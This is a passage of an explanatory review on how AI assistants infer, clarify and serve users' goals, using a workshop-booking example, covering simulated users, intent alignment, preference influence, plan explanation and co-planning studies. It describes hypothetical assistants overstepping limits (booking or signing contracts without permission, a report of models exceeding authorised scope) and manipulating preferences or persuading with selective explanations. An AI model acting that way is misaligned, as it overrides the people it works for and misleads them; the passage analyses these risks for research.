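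A remedy that takes fewer resources is to give the model playing the user a better persona. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that writes personas for simulated users, starting from four traits: terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. The personas vary the user's manner but keep the goal fixed. A language model repeatedly rewrites the program, and the method keeps the versions that score highest. The score measures how closely the simulated users resemble real ones on 19 features, such as words per turn and how much identifying information they give at the start. It also rewards variety, so that the program does not produce only one convincing type of user.

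Human judges took the resulting simulated users for real people 80.4 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as they did the standard ones. Assistants trained with them had 23 per cent more task success with real users than the default baselines. Suh and colleagues' personas, which came from a fixed pool, improved the assistant on a benchmark of real users' requests, but less than the WildChat user did. Fitting the personas to real conversations may explain the difference, but the two studies used different tasks and models. The 19 features describe how people write, so a simulated user could match them all and still know exactly what it wants from the first turn, unlike the workshop's host.

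Cooperative users distort how often an assistant asks questions, but it is hard to say in which direction. If they volunteer every requirement, the assistant has little to ask about and may learn to ask too rarely. But questions seem to be little trouble when users answer them all promptly and correctly, so the assistant may learn to ask more than a busy user would tolerate.

Wu and colleagues checked whether their results depended on using GPT-4.1 as the user by having three other models play the user on 60 of the tasks. Involving the user helped every time, but with GPT-4.1 as the assistant, the gain in completed tasks ranged from 11.7 to 25.0 percentage points depending on which model played the user. All four users were simulated by models, like those that misled the training in the other study, so the finding that involving the user helps is more reliable than the estimates of how much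 it helps.

Their completion rates also don't penalize questions. They record the number of turns separately, so an assistant that asks ten questions gets the same credit for a finished task as one that asks two. For a real host, the threshold of 0.933 would depend on how disruptive an interruption is for her. Designers will have to learn that from real people, for example from how often they ignore a question or tell the assistant to get on with it.

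## When the request, the intention and the person's values differ

A well-timed question helps only if the assistant knows what it is trying to achieve. Suppose the host writes, "Find me the cheapest venue that holds forty." The community hall is the cheapest, but it has steps at the entrance, and two of her guests use wheelchairs. The cheapest venue that everyone can enter is a room above a restaurant, but the wheelchair users would have to take the goods lift behind the kitchen. The room beside the station costs more, but all forty guests would use the same door.

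The hall satisfies the literal request. The room above the restaurant probably satisfies her intention, since she intends to spend little on a workshop that all her guests can attend. Only the station room fits her values if, on reflection, she would not want two colleagues to have to enter past the bins. In an assistance game, the hidden parameter θ could represent her request, her intention or her values. The mathematics works equally well for each, so the designers have to choose which one θ represents.

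### Trying to do what someone wants

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He later used the more specific name "intent alignment", for example in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety. The definition covers the assistant's motive, not its knowledge or ability. If the assistant books the hall because it wrongly believes that the host cares only about price, it has made a mistake but is still aligned in Christiano's sense.

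Value alignment sets a stricter standard for results. The assistant must serve the host's values, so booking the hall in good faith is not enough. An assistant can also meet this standard and fail Christiano's. Suppose the host has heard about the steps and still says to book the hall. If the assistant books the station room without telling her, it may serve her values better than she does herself, but it is no longer trying to do what she wants.

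Christiano's definition also limits the assistant's job. The host cares far more about her parents being well looked after than about any workshop, but she does not want the assistant to ring their doctor. An assistant that pursued everything she values would have no obvious reason not to ring.

### Wrong expectations of the assistant

People choose their words partly by predicting what the assistant will do with them, and they often predict wrongly. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) presents a planning method built around this problem. In its example, someone asks a household robot for a cup of tea. She wants good tea but has not said so, and the robot would use the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. She does explain that the robot should fetch the ladder, climb up, take the good leaves and make the tea, but she does not know that it cannot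 climb ladders. The robot cannot follow her plan, but the plan still shows that she expected tea made from the good leaves.

The stated goal G, the real goal G\* and the outcome S that she expects from her plan are each written as a set of facts. The method assumes that G ⊆ G\* ⊆ S, which means that the outcome she expects includes everything she wants, along with things she does not care about, such as a ladder beside the cupboard. The robot has to achieve all of G\* while asking as few questions as possible.

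The same thing could happen with the workshop. The host asks for a room for forty and adds, "Sign in to my university account, switch on the step-free filter, pick a room and book it." The assistant cannot sign in to that account, but it can find the same rooms on a public website. She expects to end up with a room that has step-free access and that the university account has paid for. The algorithm then works as follows:

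1. It checks that the stated goal is possible. The assistant can book a room, so it continues.
2. It checks whether the whole expected outcome is possible. If so, the assistant brings it about and asks nothing. Here the account makes this impossible.
3. It ranks the facts she did not state by how useful a question about each would be, and asks about the most useful one.
4. If she says that the fact matters, it checks that everything she has confirmed is still possible, and stops if not. If she says that it doesn't matter, it drops the fact and checks whether all the others are possible together. If they are, the assistant carries out that plan. Otherwise it asks about the next fact.

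The best question to ask is whether the booking has to be paid for from the university account. If it does, no plan will work and the assistant can stop. If not, the assistant can book a step-free room without asking about access, because it can provide one whether or not she needs it. Asking about access instead would leave the payment question unresolved.

To rank the questions, the algorithm also estimates how likely each fact *f* is to be part of her goal:

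p(f ∈ G\*) ∝ exp(−β · |C(π) − C(π_f)|)

C(π) is the number of steps in her plan, and C(π_f) is the number in the shortest plan that would achieve both the stated goal and *f*, given how she thinks the assistant works. Her plan has four steps. If she thinks the filter works only after signing in, the shortest way to get a step-free room also takes four, so with β = 1 the fact that the room is step-free gets a weight of 1. Getting a room that the account pays for takes three steps, so that fact gets a weight of 0.37. A fact that would hold for any booking, such as the room having chairs, takes two steps and gets 0.14. People usually take extra steps for a reason, and her interest in access would explain all the extra steps in her plan.

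Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that asking "Is that all you need?" would fail. People don't think to specify that tea needs water, because they don't imagine making it any other way. Their robot therefore asks about particular facts, such as whether the person would mind if the tea contained no water.

They tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, with a program answering in place of a person. In 13 of them the robot asked nothing, because it could achieve everything the person expected. In the worst case it asked an average of 29.3 questions, compared with 55 for a robot that asked about every fact. Both are more than a real host would tolerate. Even in the tea example it asked 4.2 questions on average and sometimes eight, although one about the ladder would have been enough. The method also assumes the robot knows what the person believes about it, which may be the hardest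 thing to find out.

Its guarantee covers what the outcome contains but little of what else happens along the way. The assistant could make every fact the host expected true and also email her whole guest list. Designers can add facts such as "nobody has contacted the guests", but only for side effects they anticipate.

### Limits that nobody mentioned

When the host asks for a venue, she leaves out some of her requirements and most of the limits on how the assistant may get one. She has not said whether it may sign a contract, pay a deposit or write to people in her name. The assistant can know her values and still not know these limits. Suppose it correctly infers that she cares about access, and writes to the two wheelchair users to ask what they need. She would have wanted someone to ask, but she had meant to do it herself, in person, so the assistant was wrong to assume it had her permission.

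Long tasks give an assistant more chances to make this mistake. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of crossing a limit she never stated, the assistant has a 9.6 per cent chance of crossing at least one in ten steps and a 63 per cent chance in a hundred. Real mistakes tend to cluster, which makes at least one breach less likely but also means that a single misreading can affect many steps. OpenAI said in July and again in September 2026 that some of its models had exceeded their authorised scope during long-running work. Greater ability may not solve this, since a more capable assistant can also find more ways to do a task that its user never thought to forbid.

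Designers can discourage unauthorised steps with a penalty or make them unavailable. Suppose that the host is on a flight and that signing a contract without her permission carries a penalty of 3. The venues are worth the same as before (10 if right, −5 if wrong, 6 for the compromise), and the compromise needs no signature. If the assistant believes with probability 0.914 that the station room is right, signing for it is worth 5.71, so the assistant holds the compromise. At 0.95, signing is worth 6.25, so the assistant signs without permission. The designers can prevent this, however confident the assistant is, by removing signing from its available actions until the host allows it.

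A list of permitted actions will have gaps too, because the host can't foresee every action, just as she can't foresee every requirement. The default for unlisted actions therefore matters more than the length of the list. It seems sensible to forbid unlisted actions that cost money, commit her to something or send something out under her name, and to allow those she can easily undo.

### Preferences that form during planning

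So far the host has known what she wants, even when she has not said it. But she may have no view about hearing loops until the assistant mentions that the station room has one and she remembers a colleague who wears hearing aids. *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that help people shop and book travel, includes such cases. Its simulated users have four types of preference:

- hard underspecified preferences, which are firm requirements that the user reveals only when asked;
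- soft underspecified preferences, which the user would give up with some loss of satisfaction;
- unachievable preferences, where nothing available fits and the user has to settle for an alternative;
- triggered preferences, which the user expresses only after the assistant mentions the relevant feature.

Each domain has 100 scenarios, with about five preferences per scenario in shopping and eleven in travel. GPT-5.1 played the user throughout. The table gives two of the five models' average scores, out of 1, for each type of preference in the tasks they completed.

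| Preference | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping | GPT-5.1, shopping | Claude Sonnet 4.5, travel | GPT-5.1, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecified | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Soft underspecified | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Unachievable | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall but satisfied every preference in only 26 per cent of the shopping tasks and 21 per cent of the travel tasks. Soft preferences look easy partly because an unmet one still earns some credit. *ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest in both domains, but the scores clearly support this only for shopping. In travel, Claude did slightly better on triggered preferences than on unachievable ones. The shopping scenarios contain only about 35 triggered preferences in total, so the very low scores on them are based on few cases. Newer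 models may do better.

The models also tried the tasks with a prompt that made them state, before every step, whether they had any uncertainty to raise with the user. This barely changed the results for the stronger models. Llama-3.1-70B asked so many questions that the share of travel tasks it completed fell from 95.7 to 22.5 per cent. Extra questions are unlikely to help with triggered preferences, because the user has nothing to report yet. The host would answer no to "Do you need anything else?", but telling her that the station room has a hearing loop and the hall doesn't would give her something to react to.

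However, the simulated users' instructions contained every preference from the start, with a rule to reveal some of them only when the assistant named the right feature, so the users did not really form new preferences. The benchmark therefore tests whether an assistant can uncover a requirement by showing options, and the right answer stays the same however the assistant presents them. With a real host, the assistant's description of the hearing loop may also persuade her to want a room she would otherwise have thought too expensive.

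### Preferences that the assistant can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover such influence. In an assistance game, θ is hidden but fixed. In their model it can change along with the state, and the assistant's actions affect both:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here θ stands for everything in the person's mind that affects how she evaluates outcomes, including her beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The same plan can be good under one θ and bad under another, and the model does not determine which θ should count. Better inference would not solve this problem, because Carroll and colleagues already assume that the assistant knows θ and how it will change.

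In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He does not want to see any, but if he sees one he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. The first one scores −100 by the standards he has at that moment, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. A system that maximises the sum of these scores will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

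Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause the change. A shorter planning horizon removes some bad incentives but creates others. For example, clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted recommender uses it, while a far-sighted one may not.

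They then compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose evaluation counts.

| Notion | Preferences that judge the plan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The ones she has at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The ones she ends up with | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial reward | The ones she starts with | Can lock them in, or make her later self miserable |
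| Natural shifts reward | The ones she would have had at each moment without the assistant | Gives up on helping her develop better ones, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The ones she has at each moment, provided that the assistant does not alter how they develop | Often leaves the assistant with nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The ones she has now, looking one step ahead | Still allows clickbait and limits what the assistant can do |
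| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change her |
| ParetoUD | All the ones she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Judging an assistant by the person's initial reward gives it no credit for pleasing a changed person, but it can also lead the assistant to keep promoting a life the person has come to hate. Carroll and colleagues show this with a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. The assistant motivates him to become one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

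ParetoUD is their own proposal, and "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π passes if every possible θ rates it at least as highly as the policy of doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for all θ

Among the policies that pass, the assistant chooses one that it cannot improve for any θ without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every version of the person would accept. But the test can be absurdly strict. Before the host thinks about her guests, she cares only about the rent, and by that standard a plan that ends in the station room is worse than leaving her to book the hall. The assistant would have to keep quiet about the steps. Designers could avoid this by treating her ignorance as part of the situation instead of part of θ, but they would then have to decide which changes of mind count as learning, a decision the test was meant to make unnecessary.

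All eight face the same conflict when one version of the host thinks an action is better than doing nothing and another thinks it is worse. An objective can let one version's judgement override the other's, but then the assistant may gain by influencing her to become the version that prevails. Or it can require both to agree, and the assistant may be unable to act at all. Carroll and colleagues use small examples to show that each notion fails in some case, but they do not prove that every other notion must fail. They find it somewhat reassuring that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of this.

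They also observe that a different story with the same numbers can make the same influence look welcome. Bob's numbers would fit a pupil who hates her first piano lesson and later loves to play. So designers cannot identify manipulation from the rewards alone, or by asking whether people are satisfied. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. A host who settles for the hall after a week of remarks about her budget may report the same satisfaction as one who chose it freely.

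### What an assistant should serve

Suppose the host has heard about the steps, remembers her two guests and writes, "Book the hall anyway." What the assistant should do depends on what it is supposed to serve.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the papers on assistance games, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that machines should aim to satisfy people's preferences while staying uncertain about what those are. An assistant that follows this approach looks for the reasons behind a request, so it can catch what the request leaves out. In this case it might infer from the host's earlier choices of venue that she may regret the booking. But it could also become paternalistic, placing its estimate of her real preferences above what she has just said. Russell answers this concern with the off-switch game argument, which holds only if the assistant's model of the person is roughly right.

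In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is always a preference to infer. The host may have no set way of weighing rent against a colleague's dignity, and an assistant that calculated one would be making it up. They consider reward learning suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. A defender of Russell can reply that the assistant need not measure everything on one scale, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list models that allow incomplete preferences. But such a model will sometimes fail to rank the two venues, and then the host has to choose.

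On Christiano's view, the assistant should serve her present intention and book the hall, perhaps after checking that it has understood her. This leaves the decision to her. It also makes the designers' job easier, because an assistant that is really trying to help will look for better evidence of what she wants and weigh whether a question is worth the interruption. But an assistant with good motives can still produce terrible results, and it can be hard to tell whether an assistant is mistaken about her wishes or pursuing something else. For example, if its model of people assumes that everybody wants the cheapest venue, it is unclear in what sense it is trying to do what she wants.

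Her present intention may also result from the assistant's earlier remarks. Christiano's defenders can answer that she does not want to be manipulated, so an assistant trying to do what she wants will not try to manipulate her. This answer covers deliberate manipulation, but not an assistant that sincerely offers her bad but persuasive arguments.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant follow norms suited to its role. A specialised assistant would follow the standards of its task, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. A competent event organiser, for example, checks access even if the client doesn't mention it, and does not sign contracts without authority. Such norms provide the missing access requirement and the limit on authority without any inference about this particular host. They can also protect the two guests, whom the assistant does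 not work for. The assistant might book the hall for the host but refuse to tell the guests that the building is accessible.

Norms can also be paternalistic, because they can impose the views of whoever writes them. An assistant that refused every venue with steps would be no use to a host whose two guests had already asked to join by video. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that everyone with a stake should negotiate the standards, and that different systems can follow different ones. This explains where the norms would get their authority, but not how people would agree on them. They present the paper as a critical review and research agenda, and do not claim to have settled the question.

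Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, propose that the assistant and the person adapt to each other. They use a POMDP whose state has two parts: the visible progress of the task, *e*, and the person's hidden state of mind, *p*, which includes her trust and expectations. The reward also has two parts, one for the task and one for her satisfaction:

R(e, p, a) = ⟨r_task(e, a), r_sat(e, p, a)⟩

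The assistant may then give up some speed to improve *p*. For example, if it had ordered lunch twice by mistake, it might show the host each booking for a while so that she could see it had become more careful. Tsoi and colleagues argue that whatever an assistant does, including waiting, affects the person's state of mind. If designers leave this influence out of the model, it still occurs, but they can't limit it.

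Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant that can improve someone's state of mind could manipulate them by the same means, a problem they call "influential inseparability". The problem is serious for their reward because its satisfaction term resembles the real-time reward in Carroll and colleagues' comparison and so has the same weakness. Tsoi and colleagues also suggest that an assistant might sometimes aim to surprise people pleasantly by exceeding their low expectations. An assistant could easily do this by lowering expectations first, for example by telling the host that every room has probably gone and then finding one.

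The safeguards they suggest include a limit on how fast the assistant may change a person's trust, but nobody has tested it here. The limit would need an exception for bad news, since trust should fall quickly after a serious mistake. In their only experiment, which was preliminary, students were told to steer a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently. Observers who did not know the instructions gave ratings that correlated with them at 0.69. Unsurprisingly, this confirms that a robot's behaviour affects how competent it looks, but it does not test whether an assistant can manage trust without abusing it.

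These positions conflict less if each is applied to a different decision. The host's stated intention, within the permissions she has given, is the best guide to what the assistant should do. The assistant's estimate of her values is more useful for deciding what to mention before she chooses, because a mistake then only gives her a little more to read and doesn't lose her deposit. Norms can rule out what the assistant should not do for any host, such as misleading the guests. So the assistant should tell her about the steps once, along with the price of the alternatives, and book the hall if she still wants it. Raising the subject until she gave in would be manipulation, even if it served her own values.

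A single mention can still steer her, depending on which alternatives the assistant lists and leaves out. She can't use any of the eight notions to determine whether the assistant informed her or persuaded her to book a room. She can judge this better if she can see which venues it considered and why it dropped some of them.

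## Explaining, editing and approving a plan

Suppose the assistant shows the host a plan that books the station room for 800 euros. She knows that the community hall costs 200 and concludes that the assistant has made a mistake. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that a plan can look wrong because the person pictures the task differently from the system that made it. The assistant should then find the differences that matter and explain only those, since the host already knows most of the facts it used. The paper calls this model reconciliation.

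### The smallest correction

In one example, a robot has to carry a block across a room. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives over and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know that this robot may topple if it drives with its arm out will think the tucking is a wasted step. The plan will make sense to him once he is told that the robot must tuck in its arm before moving, even if he never learns that it must also crouch before moving and that tucking in the arm lowers its body.

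Let Mᴬ be the assistant's model of the task and Mᴴ the person's. Each contains the available actions, with their requirements, effects and costs, as well as the starting situation and the goal. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan that works in M. A plan needs explaining when it is the cheapest in the assistant's model but not in the person's:

C(π, Mᴬ) = C\*(Mᴬ), but C(π, Mᴴ) > C\*(Mᴴ)

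The assistant looks for the smallest set of corrections to Mᴴ, all of them true in Mᴬ, that produces a model M′ in which its plan is the cheapest:

C(π, M′) = C\*(M′)

In the workshop example, suppose that only the price matters, not the steps at the hall. The host knows that a coach costs 700 euros, but not that her guests would need one to reach the hall. In her model, the station room costs 600 euros more than the best plan. Telling her that the guests need a coach is enough to make the station room cheaper in her model, because it raises the cost of the hall to 900 euros.

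This explanation can still fail later. Suppose a colleague tells her that the station room requires a technician, who usually costs 150 euros. She doesn't know that the rent already includes one, so she again thinks the hall is cheaper.

| What the host has learned so far | Station room, in her model | Hall, in her model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two rents | 800 | 200 |
| The hall needs a coach | 800 | 900 |
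| The station room needs a technician | 950 | 900 |
| The rent includes the technician | 800 | 900 |

Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of explanation, which must remain valid whatever else the person may learn from the assistant's model. Here the assistant would have to mention both the coach and the included technician at the start, which adds a fact the host may never need.

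An explanation can also persuade her without being complete. The basic definition only requires the corrections to narrow the gap between the plan and the best alternative. If the hall also charged 150 euros for cleaning and the assistant told her only that, the gap would shrink from 600 to 450 euros. She might then accept the station room, even though the hall would still be the better choice based on what she had heard. Even an explanation that closes the gap leaves out every difference that doesn't affect the comparison.

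A plan often has more than one smallest explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some of them more than others, even when they are formally equivalent. An assistant could use these preferences to choose the clearest explanation, or the one most likely to get the plan approved quickly. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without the requirement that every correction be true in Mᴬ, a planner could lie by generating explanations that contradict its own model.

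They tested the method on three standard planning domains, with no human participants. In a block-stacking domain where the two models differed in ten facts, the smallest explanation contained two or three. In a delivery domain with five differences, it contained four or five, so it was little or no shorter than a full list. The search slows down quickly as the number of differences grows, because ten differences allow 1,024 possible models and the program may have to plan again in each one. On one stacking problem, going from three differences to ten raised the search time from 18 seconds to nearly two hours.

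The method assumes that the assistant knows exactly what the person believes about the task, and that she can plan as well as it can. It also corrects only her model, never the assistant's, so if the guests could walk to the hall, the assistant would be presenting its own mistake to her as a correction. Chakraborti and colleagues allow that she may argue back and change the assistant's model, but their algorithm does not cover this. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) gives her a more active part by treating her questions as extra constraints on the planning problem. If she asks "Why not the hall?", the assistant can plan again with the hall as a requirement and show her that the bill now includes a coach, and she can then dispute whether the coach is needed.

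### Plans that look right without an explanation

The assistant can also choose a plan that the person already expects, which researchers call an explicable plan. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) measures explicability by the distance between the assistant's plan and the plans the person would expect. An explicable plan must still work in the assistant's model, but it may not be the best plan available. For example, the host may expect the assistant to order lunch only after the guests have replied. The assistant could wait and lose the caterer's early-booking discount, or order early and explain why.

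Sometimes no such plan exists. To hold the workshop at the hall, the assistant would have to hire the coach, and in the host's model that would spend 700 euros for no reason. Every plan that works therefore looks wrong to her until she hears about the coach.

Plans can also be legible, which means that their early steps show what the assistant is trying to achieve. If the assistant starts by asking each venue about ramps, the host can tell that it is planning for access. She couldn't tell this from a question about how many people each room holds, because she would expect that question under almost any plan. So a plan can match her expectations without revealing its aim.

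A plan that matches the host's expectations saves her time but teaches her nothing. She will go on believing the hall costs 200 euros and may book it herself next year. Such a plan seems acceptable for deciding which of two phone calls to make first, but a poor choice for any decision she will make again.

### A plan that both partners can edit

Explaining a plan does not change it, but in co-planning the person and the assistant write and revise an explicit plan together, before or while they carry it out. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that works this way. An orchestrator agent splits a task into parts and assigns them to other agents, which browse the web, run code and handle files. The system also treats the person as a member of this team.

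If a person's request is unclear, the orchestrator first asks a question. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The person can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and execution starts only after she accepts the plan. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as computer programs, which could express more but would be harder for people to read.

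Showing a person the plan before carrying it out may have four benefits. She may notice that the system has misunderstood her request while the mistake is still easy to correct. She may know something relevant to the method, for example that a particular laptop charger is officially sold only on the manufacturer's website and not on Amazon. She may be better than the system at planning in that field. And once she knows the plan, she may not need to watch its execution so closely.

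Mozannar and colleagues present these benefits as hypotheses. They evaluated Magentic-UI as a whole by running it alone on standard benchmarks, pairing it with simulated users, observing real users and testing its safety. Co-planning is only one of six ways for people to take part in the system, with others such as approving risky actions and taking over the browser, so these evaluations alone cannot show how much the plan editor contributes.

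Cocoa, an earlier system for scientific research, has a similar plan editor in which the person or the agent can take each step. The host could call the two wheelchair users herself and leave the caterers to the assistant. According to Mozannar and colleagues, Cocoa has a single agent and, unlike Magentic-UI, does not let the agent hand control back to the person during the work. Magentic-UI's orchestrator can ask the person for help with a step, but its instructions are to do so only after the other agents have failed.

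A list of steps shows what the partners will do but not why. *CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) displays the person's reasoning next to the conversation. The system picks out her beliefs, preferences, constraints and factual statements, and shows them in a graph with arrows between those that affect one another. For the workshop, it might draw an arrow from "two guests use wheelchairs" to "step-free venue", and another from there to "less money for lunch". If the two guests decide to join by video, the host can change the first item and see which later decisions depended on it. The assistant's suggestions go into a separate draft, and only what she confirms enters the graph, which makes it harder to mistake the assistant's ideas for hers.

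Twelve experienced users of language models tried CogInstrument and an ordinary chat interface running the same model. They planned trips, or fitness and study schedules, and halfway through each task the researchers added three conflicting constraints. On a 17-item questionnaire, the average rating was higher with CogInstrument (5.80 out of 7) than with chat (3.34). The largest difference, 5.97 against 2.89, was on whether the system's responses reflected the reasons behind a participant's preferences. One participant resolved a conflict by changing an arrow in the graph from "constraint" to "support", instead of restating what he wanted as he would have had to in a chat.

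These ratings come from a questionnaire that Wang and colleagues designed around the features of their system, so they are probably biased in its favour. The two systems did not differ on a standard usability scale, and participants found the graph more mentally demanding. Nobody scored the finished plans or checked how accurately the system had extracted people's reasons, so the study does not show whether people who felt well understood also got good itineraries.

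### Editing a plan as a graph

AMBIPOM, another research prototype, gives people several ways to edit the same plan. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare these editing methods and scored the results. An AMBIPOM plan is a directed acyclic graph, a set of boxes joined by arrows that never lead back to an earlier box. Each box is a subtask for one of four agents, which specialise in code, mathematics, web search and common sense. Each arrow carries the result of one subtask to the next.

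People can edit the graph in four main ways:

- by hand, adding, deleting or rewriting single boxes and arrows;
- with an automatic tool that splits a box into several or merges several into one;
- in words, asking the language model to rewrite the whole plan;
- in words, after selecting part of the plan, so that the model rewrites only that part.

Thirteen people from an industry research lab each worked on eight questions, such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. Each question came with a plan that could contain errors, and participants had to repair it and find the answer. They had all the tools for four questions and a basic version for the other four, which offered only manual edits and rewrites of the whole plan.

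| | Basic tools | All tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Essential steps in the plan, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per question | 8.16 | 8.26 |
| Editing operations per question | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Mental effort of editing by hand, out of 7 | 4.39 | 3.92 |

The advanced tools made editing feel easier but did not produce better plans. The gap in correct answers was four questions out of 52, which is too small to show that the tools did harm but gives designers a reason not to treat ease of use as evidence of quality. With the advanced version, participants who used automatic splitting and merging tended to get better results than those who rewrote a selected part in words. But participants chose their own tools, so the difference may come from the kinds of errors they were fixing.

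Participants mixed the methods, and many asked the model in writing for a broad change and then fixed the details by hand. They considered editing by hand safe but laborious. One compared having the model rewrite the whole plan to "rolling a dice", because it might break parts that were already right. Of their 178 written messages, 169 gave instructions such as "split this node", and only nine described a problem for the model to solve. Participants had evidently worked out the repair before asking for it, so the model mostly saved them typing.

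### Why rewriting one part can fail

He, Kim and colleagues also tested the language model's edits without human participants. They broke 200 correct plans in known ways to produce 1,150 faulty ones, each with a written instruction describing the fix. For the arithmetic problems, they ran the repaired plans and checked the answers. The answers were correct 84.0 per cent of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan and 54.5 per cent when it rewrote only the selected part.

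| Repair needed | Whole plan | Selected part | Selected part, with the whole plan visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86.0% | 12.8% | 37.8% |
| Change a step's description | 86.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| Give a step to another agent | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Merge two successive steps | 86.0% | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| Merge two parallel steps | 76.0% | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| All repairs | 84.0% | 54.5% | 65.7% |

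Almost all the difference comes from adding a missing step and merging two parallel steps. Both repairs change how results flow between parts of the plan. When the model rewrites a selected part, it is given only that part with its inputs and outputs, and it cannot change those connections.

Suppose the workshop plan has a step that adds the rent to the price of lunch, and the host selects this step and asks the model to include the price of the coach. An agent needs the number of guests to price a coach, but that number is elsewhere in the plan, and no arrow brings it into the selected part. The model can write a coach step that looks sensible, but the step will lack this number. If the model rewrites the whole plan instead, it can add the missing arrow.

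Showing the model the whole plan while it rewrote one part raised the average to 65.7 per cent correct, so missing context explains some of the failures. Letting it change the connections as well lowered the figure to 50.6 per cent, because its changes spread into parts that had been right. Some of the gap between editing the whole plan and editing a selected part may also come from the wording of the instructions. Those for the whole plan named each step by its number, while those for a selected part used phrases such as "this step".

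When the model rewrote only the selected part of a plan, every step outside the selection stayed the same in all repairs on the full benchmark. When it rewrote whole plans, between 97.3 and 100 per cent of those steps stayed the same on average, depending on the repair. The participant who feared rolling a dice was right that a full rewrite could change any step, but few changed in these tests. The risk could be greater with real requests, since few people describe a repair as precisely as the benchmark did.

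A third method had the model list small edits, which a program then applied one by one. People can easily inspect such a list, but the method's answers were correct only 55.3 per cent of the time, and early mistakes disrupted later edits. That figure excludes 53 of the 250 repairs, in which the model proposed an edit that the program could not carry out. Counting those as failures lowers it to about 44 per cent, while the same correction lowers the selected-part method's figure only from 54.5 to 53.6 per cent.

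The planner in these experiments was GPT-4o, now an old model, and newer planners seem to make fewer mistakes to begin with. When He, Kim and colleagues had three models write plans for the 200 benchmark questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans (and 16 more that the program could not read), GPT-4o-mini produced 28 and GPT-5-mini produced five. Most faults were wrong connections or mismatched inputs, and many plans had several faults. Rewriting the whole plan repaired 16 of the 26 faulty arithmetic plans from GPT-3.5 Turbo, while rewriting a selected part repaired none. In this test another language model also had to find the faults, and it was worse at choosing which part to rewrite than at commenting on the whole plan.

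### Plausible plans and tired readers

As mistakes in a plan become rarer, a reviewer has to read more correct steps to find each one. The AMBIPOM sessions, which lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, suggest that people do not keep this up for long. Early on, participants recomputed numbers and opened intermediate results, but He, Kim and colleagues observed that they later grew tired and accepted answers that looked plausible. The participants knew language models well and said they usually verified the models' output.

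Participants checked less as the study went on, and their trust rating was higher after it than before. They rated their trust in language models' output at 3.62 out of 7 before the study and their trust in the automatic splitting and merging tools at 5.54 afterwards. Because the questions differed, the difference does not measure a change in one attitude. The decline in checking was observed, not counted. He, Kim and colleagues attribute it mainly to fatigue and haste, though some of it may have been sensible if participants had learned which results were reliable.

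In a larger experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether taking part in planning helps people judge when to trust an assistant. The 248 participants worked on six everyday tasks, including paying a credit card bill, booking a repair and planning a trip to Japan. An assistant based on GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither.

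For each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to give a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan that experts had given the top rating, or distrusted one with a lower rating. Three of the six original plans were correct, so someone who trusted all six would be right half the time. He, Demartini and Gadiraju expected editing a plan to work like debugging a program and make people think critically.

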